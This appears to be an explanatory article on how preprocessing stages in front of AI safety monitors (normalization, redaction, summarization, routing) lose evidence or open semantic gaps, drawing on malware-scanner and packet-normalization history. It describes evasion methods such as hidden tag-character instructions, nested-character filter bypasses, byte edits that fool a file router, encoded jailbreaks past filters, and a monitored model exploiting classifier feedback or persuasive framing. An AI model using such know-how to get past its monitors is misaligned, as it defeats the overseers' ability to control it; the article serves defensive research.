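# Preprocessing and sanitization before AI safety monitors: when the cleaning stage is the weak point

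## What happens to a message before a monitor reads it

In AI safety, a monitor is a model, classifier or person that reads an AI system's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks the harmful ones. Monitors are a main tool of AI control, the field that designs oversight meant to stay effective even if the model works against it. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of safety research, nearly every frontier AI system has some monitoring, though its rigour varies. Monitoring may cover the user's prompt, the model's answer, its written reasoning or its internal activity.

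Many monitors never get the raw text. Software first cleans it, cuts it, masks parts of it, or routes it to one of several monitors. A preprocessing stage is any step that changes, selects or routes a text, image or file before the monitor reads it. Sanitization is preprocessing meant to remove something harmful or hidden while keeping the legitimate content.

The practice is older than language models. An antivirus scanner must guess a file's type, unpack it, strip out irrelevant characters and pick the parts worth scanning before comparing them with a list of known viruses. In 2012, Jana and Shmatikov's *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* argued that this processing had become the weakest part of malware defence. Even crude viruses already on the scanners' lists went undetected when the files containing them caused processing errors. AI monitors use the same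 design and may have the same weakness.

### One message on its way to a verdict

A coding agent, a language model that runs commands on someone's computer, might be working on a failed software release. It writes a message with a paragraph of explanation, several thousand lines of log, and a command that would upload the log to a public debugging site. The log contains a colleague's phone number and an access key. A real deployment would put this message through some of the following steps, but rarely all of them.

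Character normalization usually comes early. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has many ways to write what looks like the same letter, and some of its characters don't appear on screen. Normalization converts the variants to one form and deletes the invisible characters, which can carry hidden text. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon Web Services, describes one range of these, the "tag" characters, which are invisible to people but which many language models can read as words.

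The message is then redacted for privacy, since neither the reviewer of the agent's work nor the database that stores the review needs the colleague's phone number. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that labels a text in one pass and masks names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers, passwords and keys. On a standard benchmark, it found 98% of the personal data, and 94% of what it masked was personal data. In OpenAI's own sample, a work email, the filter correctly masks the sender's phone number but also masks the reference number of a project file. It masks a product's launch date too, so a monitor looking for leaked launch dates would find only a placeholder.

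The log then has to be shortened, because a monitor model can take in only so much text at once (its context length) and every token (a word or fragment of a word) costs money. Truncation keeps some parts and drops the rest, while summarization is meant to keep the substance. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that compresses interactions of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens into a few hundred each, then summarizes the summaries. This also helps a monitor detect patterns across interactions. One request to click a button on a website looks like ordinary software testing, but hundreds of them from one account may be a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a monitor can detect this only if the whole series fits within its context length.

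Summaries can remove information a monitor needs, but they can also improve its performance. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as monitors of agents carrying out harmful computer tasks. The monitors averaged only 77% accuracy, and hierarchical summarization improved performance by up to 13%.

In paraphrasing, a second model rewrites the message in other words with the same meaning. Unlike the other steps, this makes the text neither shorter nor more private. It is meant to disrupt steganography, the hiding of a message inside innocent-looking content. If the agent's choice between "big" and "large" carries a signal, replacing the agent's word choices with the second model's should scramble it.

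Routing determines which classifier checks a message. Specialized classifiers are more accurate on their own kind of material, and running all of them on everything would cost too much. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gmail's malware defence routes files. Gmail first runs a quick scan for known signatures. A small neural network called Magika then guesses the file type from the first, middle and last 512 bytes, and Gmail passes the file to a scanner for that type. Similarly, the agent's upload command might go to a classifier for data leaks, which returns a verdict of allow, block or ask a human.

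### Where the stage sits

An input *x* passes through a preprocessing stage *T* before it reaches the monitor *m*, so the monitor's output is always *m(T(x))*. The placement of the stage determines what the protected system *s*, meaning whatever acts on the input, receives. An in-line stage sends its result to both the monitor and the system, so the system's output is *s(T(x))*. If the stage is monitor-side, only the monitor gets the processed version, and the system acts on the original input to produce *s(x)*.

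An example from AWS shows why the placement of the cleaning step matters. An email assistant receives an ordinary-looking message that contains, in invisible tag characters, an order to delete the entire inbox. Suppose *T* deletes all such characters. If *T* runs in-line, it removes the order from both the monitor's copy and the assistant's, so the monitor passes a harmless email and the assistant summarizes it. If *T* runs monitor-side, the monitor still passes the harmless email, but the assistant gets the original and may empty the inbox. The cleaning has then done harm, because a monitor with the raw text would have had some chance of finding the order. The underlying problem is that the monitor and the protected system interpret the same input differently, which security researchers call a semantic gap.

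An in-line stage alters the content the system works with. A masked access key no longer works, and a summarized program does not run. AWS notes that even deleting tag characters has a small side effect, because the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales depend on them and turn into plain black flags. Engineers therefore tend to apply lossy steps only to the monitor's copy. They can also combine the two placements. With normalization *T₁* in-line and redaction *T₂* monitor-side, the system acts on *s(T₁(x))* and the monitor judges *m(T₂(T₁(x)))*.

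Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes in unusual detail a preprocessing stage that changes only what the monitor reads. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks its riskier actions. Before the classifier reads the session record, software removes all of the agent's prose and all tool output, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Approved commands run exactly as the agent wrote them.

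Anthropic strips the agent's prose because it may contain a persuasive excuse ("the user implicitly approved it earlier"), and a classifier that reads the excuse may accept it. It strips tool results, such as web pages and files, because outsiders can plant instructions in them. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, those that go beyond what the user had authorized. When it removed the user's messages along with the prose and tool results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. In the notation, *m(T(x))* beat *m(x)*, but a more aggressive *T* removed information the monitor needed.

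### How a stage fails

Anthropic acknowledges that its design removes evidence the classifier may need. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never mentioned by name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query result or made it up, because the query result has been removed. Anthropic accepts this drawback for the sake of resistance to planted instructions. Summaries can also lose evidence, but less predictably. Sumers and colleagues report that staff who compared Claude's summaries with the originals judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. Those are good figures for a mix of real traffic and internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts by staff to provoke failures), but they do not measure how often a summary would remain accurate and complete if the original text were written specifically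 to mislead the summarizer.

A cleaning stage can also leave harmful content intact. AWS describes a popular filter for invisible characters that makes one pass through the text. Java stores each tag character as a pair of codes, and if someone nests one pair inside another, the filter deletes the inner character and the leftover halves join to form a new invisible one. The fix is to repeat the pass until nothing changes, so that the full filter *T* satisfies *T(T(x)) = T(x)*, and to delete stray halves too. Harmful content that survives an in-line sanitizer reaches the system. A sanitizer on the monitor's side should preserve plain evidence of harm, and the danger there is text aimed at the monitor, such as the agent's excuses.

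Attackers may also target the preprocessing stage itself. Gmail added Magika, its file router, to the pipeline to improve accuracy and reduce costs, and Magika's developers had never presented it as robust to attack. Nasr and colleagues changed 13 bytes of a malicious file and fooled Magika in 90% of cases. Gmail then sent the file to the wrong scanner, such as a PDF to a scanner for Windows programs, so the attackers avoided the harder task of defeating the PDF scanner. After the researchers and Google's engineers hardened the router, an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

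These failures overlap in practice, because an attacker who misleads a summarizer does so to make it remove evidence. Distinguishing them is still useful because each has a different fix. If the cleaning stage removes evidence, it should remove less, or a second monitor should read the original message. If the stage misses content it should have removed, it needs to be more thorough. If an attacker targets the stage itself, it should be replaced with a component that is harder to attack, or removed entirely.

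### Who is on the other side

An outside user who wants forbidden help writes the prompt, reads the answer or refusal, and can try again with a small change. An attacker can also plant instructions in a document that the model will later read, which is called prompt injection. This attacker is in a weaker position because they control one fragment of *x*, have to prepare it in advance, and may never learn whether it worked.

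The monitored model is the third possible adversary. It may be the best placed, because it writes the output that the monitor judges. It may have learned about monitoring from public descriptions in its training data, and it can get feedback while it works. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why, and stops it only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. This is sensible for an honest agent, because it then needs only one retry after a wrong refusal. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that safeguards against human misuse were not designed to withstand deliberate subversion by a model. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. It tuned the classifier to overeager agents and honest mistakes, neither of which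 involves an adversary.

Attackers differ in how much they know about *T*. A white-box attacker knows the stage's full workings, including the model's parameters. White-box access is realistic, since Google had published Magika with the same parameters as the copy in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues describe two options for a black-box attacker, who lacks this knowledge. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the live system and learns from the responses. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds an input that succeeds against a similar model they own, then replays it against the target.

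Secrecy helps somewhat. Sumers and colleagues withhold their summarizer's exact prompt to make it harder to attack, and Google's hardened router also relies on a small set of secrets. But Jana and Shmatikov called secrecy a weak defence for file processing. They found dozens of holes in commercial scanners without access to the source code, and three of their attacks got past Gmail's scanner at the time, even though they didn't know which scanner it was.

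### Counting the errors

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Engineers can usually lower one by raising the other, as Anthropic's figures for auto mode show. In auto mode, a quick yes-or-no filter reads each action first, with instructions to err towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower check that reasons before it decides.

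| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter plus slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between roughly 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it, so preprocessing was not the main cause.

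Accepting more misses to cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% makes sense because monitors check so many items. Even at 0.4%, ten million harmless items produce 40,000 false alarms, more than most organizations could have people read. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations raised a moderate-severity alert, many of them from the company's own red-teaming.

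Human reviewers are also unreliable. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Researchers usually measure attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. This rate means little without knowing how the attacker prepared. A static attack is a fixed input, collected before the defence existed and not adjusted to it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and optimized against the whole defended system, so it is a harder test to run but more informative than a static attack.

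Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models. But it had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had not adjusted them to the models or the classifier under test. With auto mode's checks switched off, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The lack of successful attacks in auto mode is therefore weak evidence about the classifier and the stripping stage in front of it.

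## What a preprocessing stage can add and what it can lose

Information theory puts a ceiling on what cleaning a message can do for a monitor. Let *X* be a message drawn from ordinary traffic, and *Y* the answer the monitor is looking for, harmful or harmless. The mutual information *I(Y;X)* measures, in bits, how far reading *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. If half the traffic is harmful, a monitor that has read nothing faces one bit of uncertainty, and a message that settles the question supplies the whole bit. The data-processing inequality states that for any stage *T* that works only on the message,

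*I(Y;T(X)) ≤ I(Y;X)*

Processing cannot make a message more informative about whether it is harmful, because anyone who has the original can run *T* on it. The processed copy is as informative as the original if *T* discards nothing relevant. If *T* does discard something relevant, no later step can recover it from the processed copy alone.

The inequality covers only stages that work from the message itself. A stage may also look something up, such as whether an upload's destination is public, and add the answer to what the monitor reads. The monitor may do better with this new information than with the raw message alone.

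### Usable information

Summaries helped the monitors that Tian and colleagues tested, although this reasoning implies that every monitor should read raw text. The explanation is that mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because an unlimited reader could decrypt them, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns nothing from them.

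Their alternative, V-information, starts from a set *V* of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. For a monitor, *V* might be everything that a classifier of a certain size can compute. Each rule reads a message and assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Let *H_V(Y|X)* be the lowest average penalty that any rule in *V* can achieve after reading the message, and *H_V(Y|∅)* the lowest it can achieve without reading anything. The usable information is the difference:

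*I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)*

Suppose again that half the messages are harmful, and all of them are encrypted. A monitor that cannot decrypt them can do no better than assign 50% probability to each answer. Its penalty is one bit per message, the same as if it hadn't seen the message, so the usable information is zero. If adding a decryption stage lets the monitor assign 90% probability to the right answer every time, the penalty falls to −log₂ 0.9, about 0.15 bits, and the usable information rises to 0.85 bits. The stage hasn't increased the mutual information, but it has let the monitor use information that was already in the messages.

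The advantage disappears if the monitor can do the stage's work itself. If *V* already contains every rule of the form "apply *T*, then judge the result", the best rule for the raw message is at least as good as the best rule for the processed one. A stage that helped a small classifier may therefore add nothing for a stronger successor, but it still discards the same information. Engineers who upgrade the monitor therefore have a reason to retest the old cleaning steps.

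*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the logarithmic penalty with any measure of success, such as accuracy, and uses this to compare how useful a text is to readers who can and cannot decode it. Both versions define usable information as an average over a distribution of messages. An adversary chooses messages that suit their purpose, so a good average does not rule out a terrible result on those messages.

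### Stage and monitor as one classifier

By definition, the preprocessing stage *T* and the monitor *m* together form one classifier, *c(x) = m(T(x))*, which takes a message and returns "allow" or "block". If an adversary needs only one harmful message that *c* allows, and doesn't care how *c* treats any other message, then the stage helps against that adversary only if it shrinks the set of harmful messages that get through, so catching more of the ordinary traffic is not enough.

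The premise about the adversary fits someone who wants a single forbidden answer. It seems to fit a click farm less well, since a click farm must get hundreds of requests through and one detection may end the scheme. But an adversary who finds one reliable way to write a request can reuse it hundreds of times.

Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful messages in their original form. Engineers then add a preprocessing stage, which exposes 10 of the 20 missed messages, perhaps by decoding them, but removes the evidence from 5 of the 80 that the monitor had caught.

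| | Monitor catches the original | Monitor misses the original |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor catches the processed copy** | 75 | 10 |
| **Monitor misses the processed copy** | 5 | 10 |

The preprocessing stage raises the catch rate from 80% to 85%, which is a real improvement on ordinary traffic. But an adversary who can write every message in the form of those 5 is never caught, even though the monitor would have caught every one without the stage.

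The original monitor wasn't safe against a determined adversary either. It missed 20 of the messages, and anyone able to write similar ones could already evade it. The new stage reduced the missed messages from 20 to 15, but that count doesn't reflect how hard each kind is to write. The 10 messages that the stage exposed may have required an unusual encoding, while the 5 that it wiped may require only some knowledge of what the stage deletes. If so, the stage has made the adversary's job easier.

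The monitor could also read both versions separately and raise an alarm if either looks harmful. It would then catch 90 of the 100, and the 10 it missed would all be messages it had missed before the stage existed. This arrangement can't make the monitor miss a message it used to catch, but it requires a second reading of every message and raises the false alarms from both readings.

### Four ways out

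The argument need not apply to an in-line stage, because such a stage can remove the harm itself. The system acts on *T(x)*, so a message is dangerous only if the harm survives processing. If an in-line filter deletes an invisible order to empty an inbox, the attacker's email still gets past the monitor but no longer has any effect. To succeed, the attacker needs an *x* whose processed version both passes the monitor and causes harm, which may be much harder to find. This works when the harm depends on the exact form of the input, as it does with hidden characters. A plain request for help with a weapon stays harmful under any rewriting that keeps its meaning. A monitor-side stage cannot remove harm this way, because the system still acts on the original input.

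The stage might also make random choices, so that the same message passes on some runs and fails on others. The adversary then looks for a message with a high probability of passing. If the best available message passes 10% of the time, a single attempt will probably fail, but ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Randomness is therefore most useful when each failure has consequences for the adversary, such as a banned account. Its usefulness also depends on nobody finding a message that passes under nearly all of the random choices. Several defences for image classifiers have relied on this assumption.

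Keeping a design secret doesn't change which messages pass, but it makes them harder to find. Many companies disclose details anyway. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which documents a feature that checks the actions of the company's coding agent Codex, links to the reviewer's full policy in a public code repository. Anthropic tells the public which parts of a session its classifier never reads. Secret parameters, like those in Google's hardened file router, are easier to defend than a secret design because their owner can replace them after a leak.

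A better reason for optimism is that a preprocessing stage can be useful even if some harmful messages still pass, provided that finding them takes more effort than the adversary is willing to spend. Hardening Gmail's router, for example, left attacks possible but made them harder to carry out and less reliable. The conclusion of the one-classifier argument is therefore too strict, because a stage helps if it makes the easiest remaining attack harder. An adaptive attack can measure this added difficulty, at least up to the skill and resources of whoever runs it, but a rise from 80% to 85% on ordinary traffic does not.

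### A limit on cheap filters

Limited compute can also favour the adversary. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that uses little compute can keep out harmful prompts. The filter in the theorem reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. Its builders may query the model while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights. The filter must also accept nearly all harmless prompts, so it cannot just reject everything.

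According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a second source of prompts that can make the model produce harmful output. The second source takes about as much computation to run as the first, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that are quick to set but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have plausible candidates, but the security of each rests on an unproved assumption.

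As in the encryption example, the prompt contains all the information needed to recognize the harm, but a filter with too little compute can use almost none of it. Adding a preprocessing stage doesn't change the result, because the stage and the filter together are one classifier, and the theorem applies to that classifier as long as it uses much less compute than the model.

Ball and colleagues have a separate result for filters that rewrite prompts. It depends on watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a text as the output of a particular model. If a suitable watermark survives every edit of some kind, then there are models and harmful prompts for which an efficient filter limited to that kind of edit will fail. No known watermark survives all possible edits, so the result does not cover a filter that rewrites freely. Another theorem also covers filters on a model's output, even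 filters that run for longer than the model. It assumes that harm appears only later, in the world, and is determined by a measure that is unavailable to both the model and the filter.

These theorems all show that certain models exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, and their proof does not imply that a commercial model behaves like it. They reply that an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for any model. This is a good argument against relying on an external filter as a guarantee. It is weaker for a company that owns the weights and can study the model directly, and the theorem does not apply to a monitor that reads the model's internal activity.

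The theorem is also limited by what "significantly faster" means. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model runs in time *t* and the filter in time *t^ε*, where *ε* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *ε* is one half and the model takes a million steps, the filter is limited to a thousand. The ratio of the model's running time to the filter's keeps growing with *t*, so in this form the theorem doesn't cover a filter that always takes a tenth as long as the model.

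The revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds some small experiments. The researchers gave two filters 1,097 known jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model break its rules. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them and ShieldGemma let through 79%. When the researchers encoded the same prompts in five simple ways, Llama Guard 2 let through between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding, and ShieldGemma between 78% and 92%. Both filters are small models from 2024, and the encodings were ordinary. A preprocessing stage could decode the prompts before the filter read them, restoring the usable information, but only for encodings that the stage's designers had anticipated.

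### What monitors lose without an attacker

Preprocessing can also lose evidence in ordinary use. In Codex, when the agent asks to act outside its restricted environment, a second agent reviews the request with a shortened transcript of the session. Lin's *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget*, a note on a change to the Codex software, describes a fault in the shortening step. If the user's messages alone exceeded the length limit, the software replaced the entire transcript with a one-line placeholder. The reviewer still saw the proposed action but could lose the recent command and result that explained it, which was a particular problem for requests to use the network. A user could have accidentally triggered the fault by pasting in a few long documents. The corrected software keeps a compact transcript instead.

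Shortening transcripts also has a benefit, because current monitors miss more dangerous actions in very long transcripts than in short ones. The most direct figures on how much evidence summaries lose still come from Anthropic's staff, who judged 2% of the summaries they checked too incomplete to support a decision about harm. That is a small loss on ordinary traffic, but with an adversary it matters more whether those summaries failed for a common reason, because the adversary could deliberately reproduce it.

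Privacy redaction is harder to assess. OpenAI's figures for Privacy Filter measure how much personal data the model finds, not what a safety monitor misses afterwards. Even a perfectly accurate filter can remove evidence. Anthropic describes a coding agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access keys. Whether this is harmful depends partly on whose keys they are. If a redaction step replaces every key with the same placeholder, the monitor cannot tell a key the user supplied from one the agent found. Giving each distinct key its own numbered placeholder would hide the keys but still let the monitor tell them apart.

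### What auto mode's classifier reads

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic deliberately removes evidence from the classifier's input. It starts by letting some actions skip the classifier, including edits inside the project folder, read-only tools such as file searches, and commands that users have approved in advance. Some users had approved every command that starts a Python program, which would let an agent do almost anything without the classifier seeing it, so auto mode suspends approvals that broad.

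For the remaining actions, the classifier gets only the user's messages and the agent's commands, without the short descriptions that the agent attaches to them. To explain what it withholds, Anthropic cites the risk of persuasive excuses and planted instructions, and adds that the classifier rarely needs tool results. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never sees the file, but it sees the agent sending passwords to an outside address, which the user didn't ask for.

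This reasoning is sound when the command looks wrong by itself, but weaker when the harm depends on a fact in the missing text, such as who owns the computing job that the agent is about to cancel. Anthropic compensates by making the classifier cautious. It treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized, and its default rules block code that the agent has copied from outside repositories. As a result, it wrongly blocks some work. A separate detector scans the tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent before the agent reads them.

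Keeping the user's messages also assumes that the user wrote them. When Claude Code hands part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so everything in them looks authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task at handover, while the classifier's input still shows that the first agent chose it. It then checks the second agent's full list of actions before the results go back to the first agent.

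Anthropic does not say how much worse the classifier did when it also read the agent's prose and the tool results. It suggests that the longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent more room to present its actions favourably, but the test could not separate these two causes. A classifier that reads long texts better would remove the need for stripping if length was the problem, but it might still be misled if the problem was the agent's framing.

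By August 2026, Anthropic had started giving the classifier more context. Software now looks up whether a code repository is public and whether the user has unsaved changes that a command would destroy. The same upload may be routine if it goes to a team's private repository but a leak if it goes to a public one, and the command alone may not show which it is. Because these facts come from outside the message, the data-processing inequality doesn't limit how much they can help. In tests on attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The 100-message example has the same pattern, with a larger loss.

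OpenAI made a different choice for Codex. Its reviewer reads the tool results that seem relevant and the agent's visible updates to the user, and it can look at files to fill gaps, though it rarely does. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also stopped 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that aimed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% across all attack categories, which included destructive deletions and data tampering. They also found cases in which it could be misled into approving a command. The figures don't show which company chose the better input, because Anthropic measured overeager actions on a few dozen real cases and OpenAI on synthetic ones, and the two reviewers run on different models. OpenAI also filters more heavily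 than the list of inputs suggests, since 9,280 actions in an illustrative sample of 10,000 stayed inside the restricted environment and never reached the reviewer.

Neither reviewer reads the agent's private chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final answers. Both companies leave it to a separate monitor. Anthropic points out that each kind of monitor can catch what the other misses, since a model may hide its intentions in its reasoning and still take a forbidden action, or reveal them there while its actions look innocent.

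Guan, Wang and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, that this source of evidence might not survive changes in training or scale. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), who cite this report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to publish the "uplift", the difference in performance between a monitor that reads the reasoning and one that sees only the actions. Engineers could use the same number to see how much worse their monitor performs when a preprocessing stage strips out the reasoning, but they would have to measure it again for each new model.

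## When the monitor and the system read the same input differently

When a classifier labels a request for poison as a chemistry question, it makes an ordinary classification error. In a semantic gap, the monitor may classify its input correctly, but the system acts on a different input. For example, the email assistant's monitor correctly classified the email it read as harmless, but the assistant read a different one.

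A semantic gap can arise without a deliberate cleaning stage. Any program that takes in structured data has a parser, which determines what each part of the data means, and two parsers may interpret the same input differently. Let *M(x)* be the monitor's parse of an input *x*, and *S(x)* the system's parse. The gap consists of the inputs for which *M(x)* and *S(x)* differ in a way that matters. Engineers can test whether the gap caused a particular miss by giving the monitor *S(x)* directly. If the monitor now detects the harm, the fault was in the parsing rather than the classifier. Training the classifier on more harmful examples would not have prevented the miss, because the classifier never received the harmful version.

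*Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) gives the classic case, a monitor that watches a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) from outside. The monitor receives raw bytes of memory, but its security rules concern files and running programs, so it has to reconstruct those from the bytes. Web applications have a similar problem when they treat a visitor's input as plain characters and a program behind them treats the same characters as commands. Researchers have studied this problem longest in network security, where they have also tried most of the possible remedies.

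### Overlapping packets

Computers send data across the internet in packets. A packet that is too large for some link on its route can travel as several fragments, each marked with its position, and the receiving computer puts them back together. A network intrusion detection system searches a copy of the passing traffic for signs of known attacks. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that such a system has to predict how each receiving computer will interpret the packets, and that the packets alone don't contain enough information to do this.

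An attacker can exploit a monitor that wrongly predicts which packets the receiver will accept in two ways. Suppose the monitor searches for the word ATTACK, and an attacker sends it one letter per packet. In an insertion attack, the attacker adds an X in a packet that the monitor accepts and the receiver discards. The receiver gets ATTACK, but the monitor reads ATXTACK and finds no match. In an evasion attack, the monitor discards a packet that the receiver accepts, such as the one containing the second A, so the monitor reads ATTCK. Making the monitor stricter about which packets it accepts makes insertion harder but evasion easier. To avoid both, the monitor has to accept exactly the packets the receiver accepts.

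Two overlapping packet fragments may contain different data for the same position, such as a K in the earlier fragment and an H in the later one. A computer that keeps the older data reads ATTACK, and one that keeps the newer data reads ATTACH. In 1998, Windows NT and Solaris always kept the older data, while Linux and several other systems kept the newer data in some kinds of overlap. A monitor that protects both Windows and Linux machines therefore can't use a single rule. It needs information about which operating system each packet is going to, and the packet doesn't contain that information.

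Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular commercial products by sending a well-known attack on web servers in various arrangements of packets. As a control, a real computer at the receiving end showed what data the packets produced when reassembled. All four products detected the attack when it arrived in ordinary packets. None detected it in any of the fragmentation tests the researchers could run, even when the fragments arrived in order and did not overlap, so an attacker could evade them just by splitting every packet. One product, Network Flight Recorder, could reassemble a fragmented packet, but it could not match a pattern in a connection whose packets came in fragments.

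Vendors could fix that failure by adding the missing reassembly step, but operating systems still reassembled overlapping data differently. Twenty-seven years later, *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) examined three widely used monitors, Suricata, Snort and Zeek. Suricata and Snort let an administrator assign each protected computer a reassembly rule for its operating system, but the rules come from tests published in 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed how they reassemble some fragments. The study tested all nine ways two pieces of data can overlap and found that all three monitors were still open to both insertion and evasion.

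A rule that is correct for every pair of pieces may still fail on three. In *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), Suricata and Snort agreed with current versions of Windows, Debian and OpenBSD on every two-piece overlap in one set of tests. With three pieces, they disagreed with these operating systems in some cases, except that Snort still agreed with Windows. The list of computers is also hard to keep up to date. According to *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network* (2017), such a list is unmanageable on a large network, where computers often change addresses and many share one.

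If the monitor instead raised an alarm whenever traffic was ambiguous, staff would spend much of their effort on false positives, because ordinary traffic contains many strange but harmless packets. On the campus network, Zeek (then called Bro) reported 2,615 inconsistent fragments in a single observation period. Staff could conclude from such an alarm only that someone might be hiding something.

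### Removing the ambiguity

*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) proposed an in-line preprocessing stage called a traffic normalizer. It sits on the only path into a network and rewrites packets so that they have one possible reading. When packets contain different versions of overlapping data, the normalizer forwards only one, so the monitor and the receiver get the same data. It doesn't need to know which version the receiver would have used. In the notation above, the aim is a stage *T* for which *M(T(x)) = S(T(x))*, even though *M(x)* and *S(x)* may differ.

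To find the ambiguities, the researchers went field by field through the header of each main internet protocol. The header is the part of a packet that contains its destination and handling instructions. For each field, they asked how receivers might interpret an unusual value differently, how a rewrite could remove the difference, and what the rewrite might break. They arrived at 73 normalizations and built 54 of them into a program called norm. They included some that addressed no known attack, because an attacker can't exploit an ambiguity that the normalizer has already removed. They also ran norm's output through norm again to confirm that nothing changed, a check that would have exposed the fault in the one-pass filter for invisible characters.

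Many of the normalizations affect only malformed packets, which legitimate software has little reason to send. Others alter traffic that follows the rules.

| Normalization | Ambiguity it removes | Cost to legitimate traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the number of further hops a packet may make | The packet may expire after the monitor has read it but before it reaches the receiver | Breaks traceroute, a tool for mapping routes, and lets packets circulate endlessly if a routing loop passes through the normalizer |
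| Clear the "don't fragment" mark | A link inside the network may drop a large packet that the monitor has read | Breaks the method computers use to find the largest packet a route can carry, which may slow traffic |
| Remove the window-scaling option, which lets a receiver accept more data at once | After a restart, the normalizer can't tell which data the receiver will accept | Slows fast connections over long distances |

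Handley and colleagues left the choice to each site, because a research laboratory with fast overseas links may value window scaling more than a small office does. They also warned that engineers tend to undervalue what a protocol's original rules make possible and give it up for short-term convenience.

A normalizer can't resolve an ambiguity when the answer depends on facts about the receiver that it can't observe. For example, TCP's urgent pointer marks a character in the data for special treatment. If a sender transmits "robot" with the pointer at the b, the receiving application gets either "robot" or "root", depending on a setting the normalizer can't inspect. Both readings are legitimate, so the normalizer has no single correct version to forward. The researchers expected this case to cause little trouble in practice.

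A normalizer between the internet and the monitor cleans incoming traffic before it reaches the monitor, but a compromised computer inside the network can send out ambiguous packets that reach the monitor first. Handley and colleagues suggested a second normalizer on the other side of the monitor. An AI agent presents the same problem, since cleaning the user's prompts and incoming documents doesn't remove ambiguities from the commands the agent writes.

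### Attacks on the normalizer

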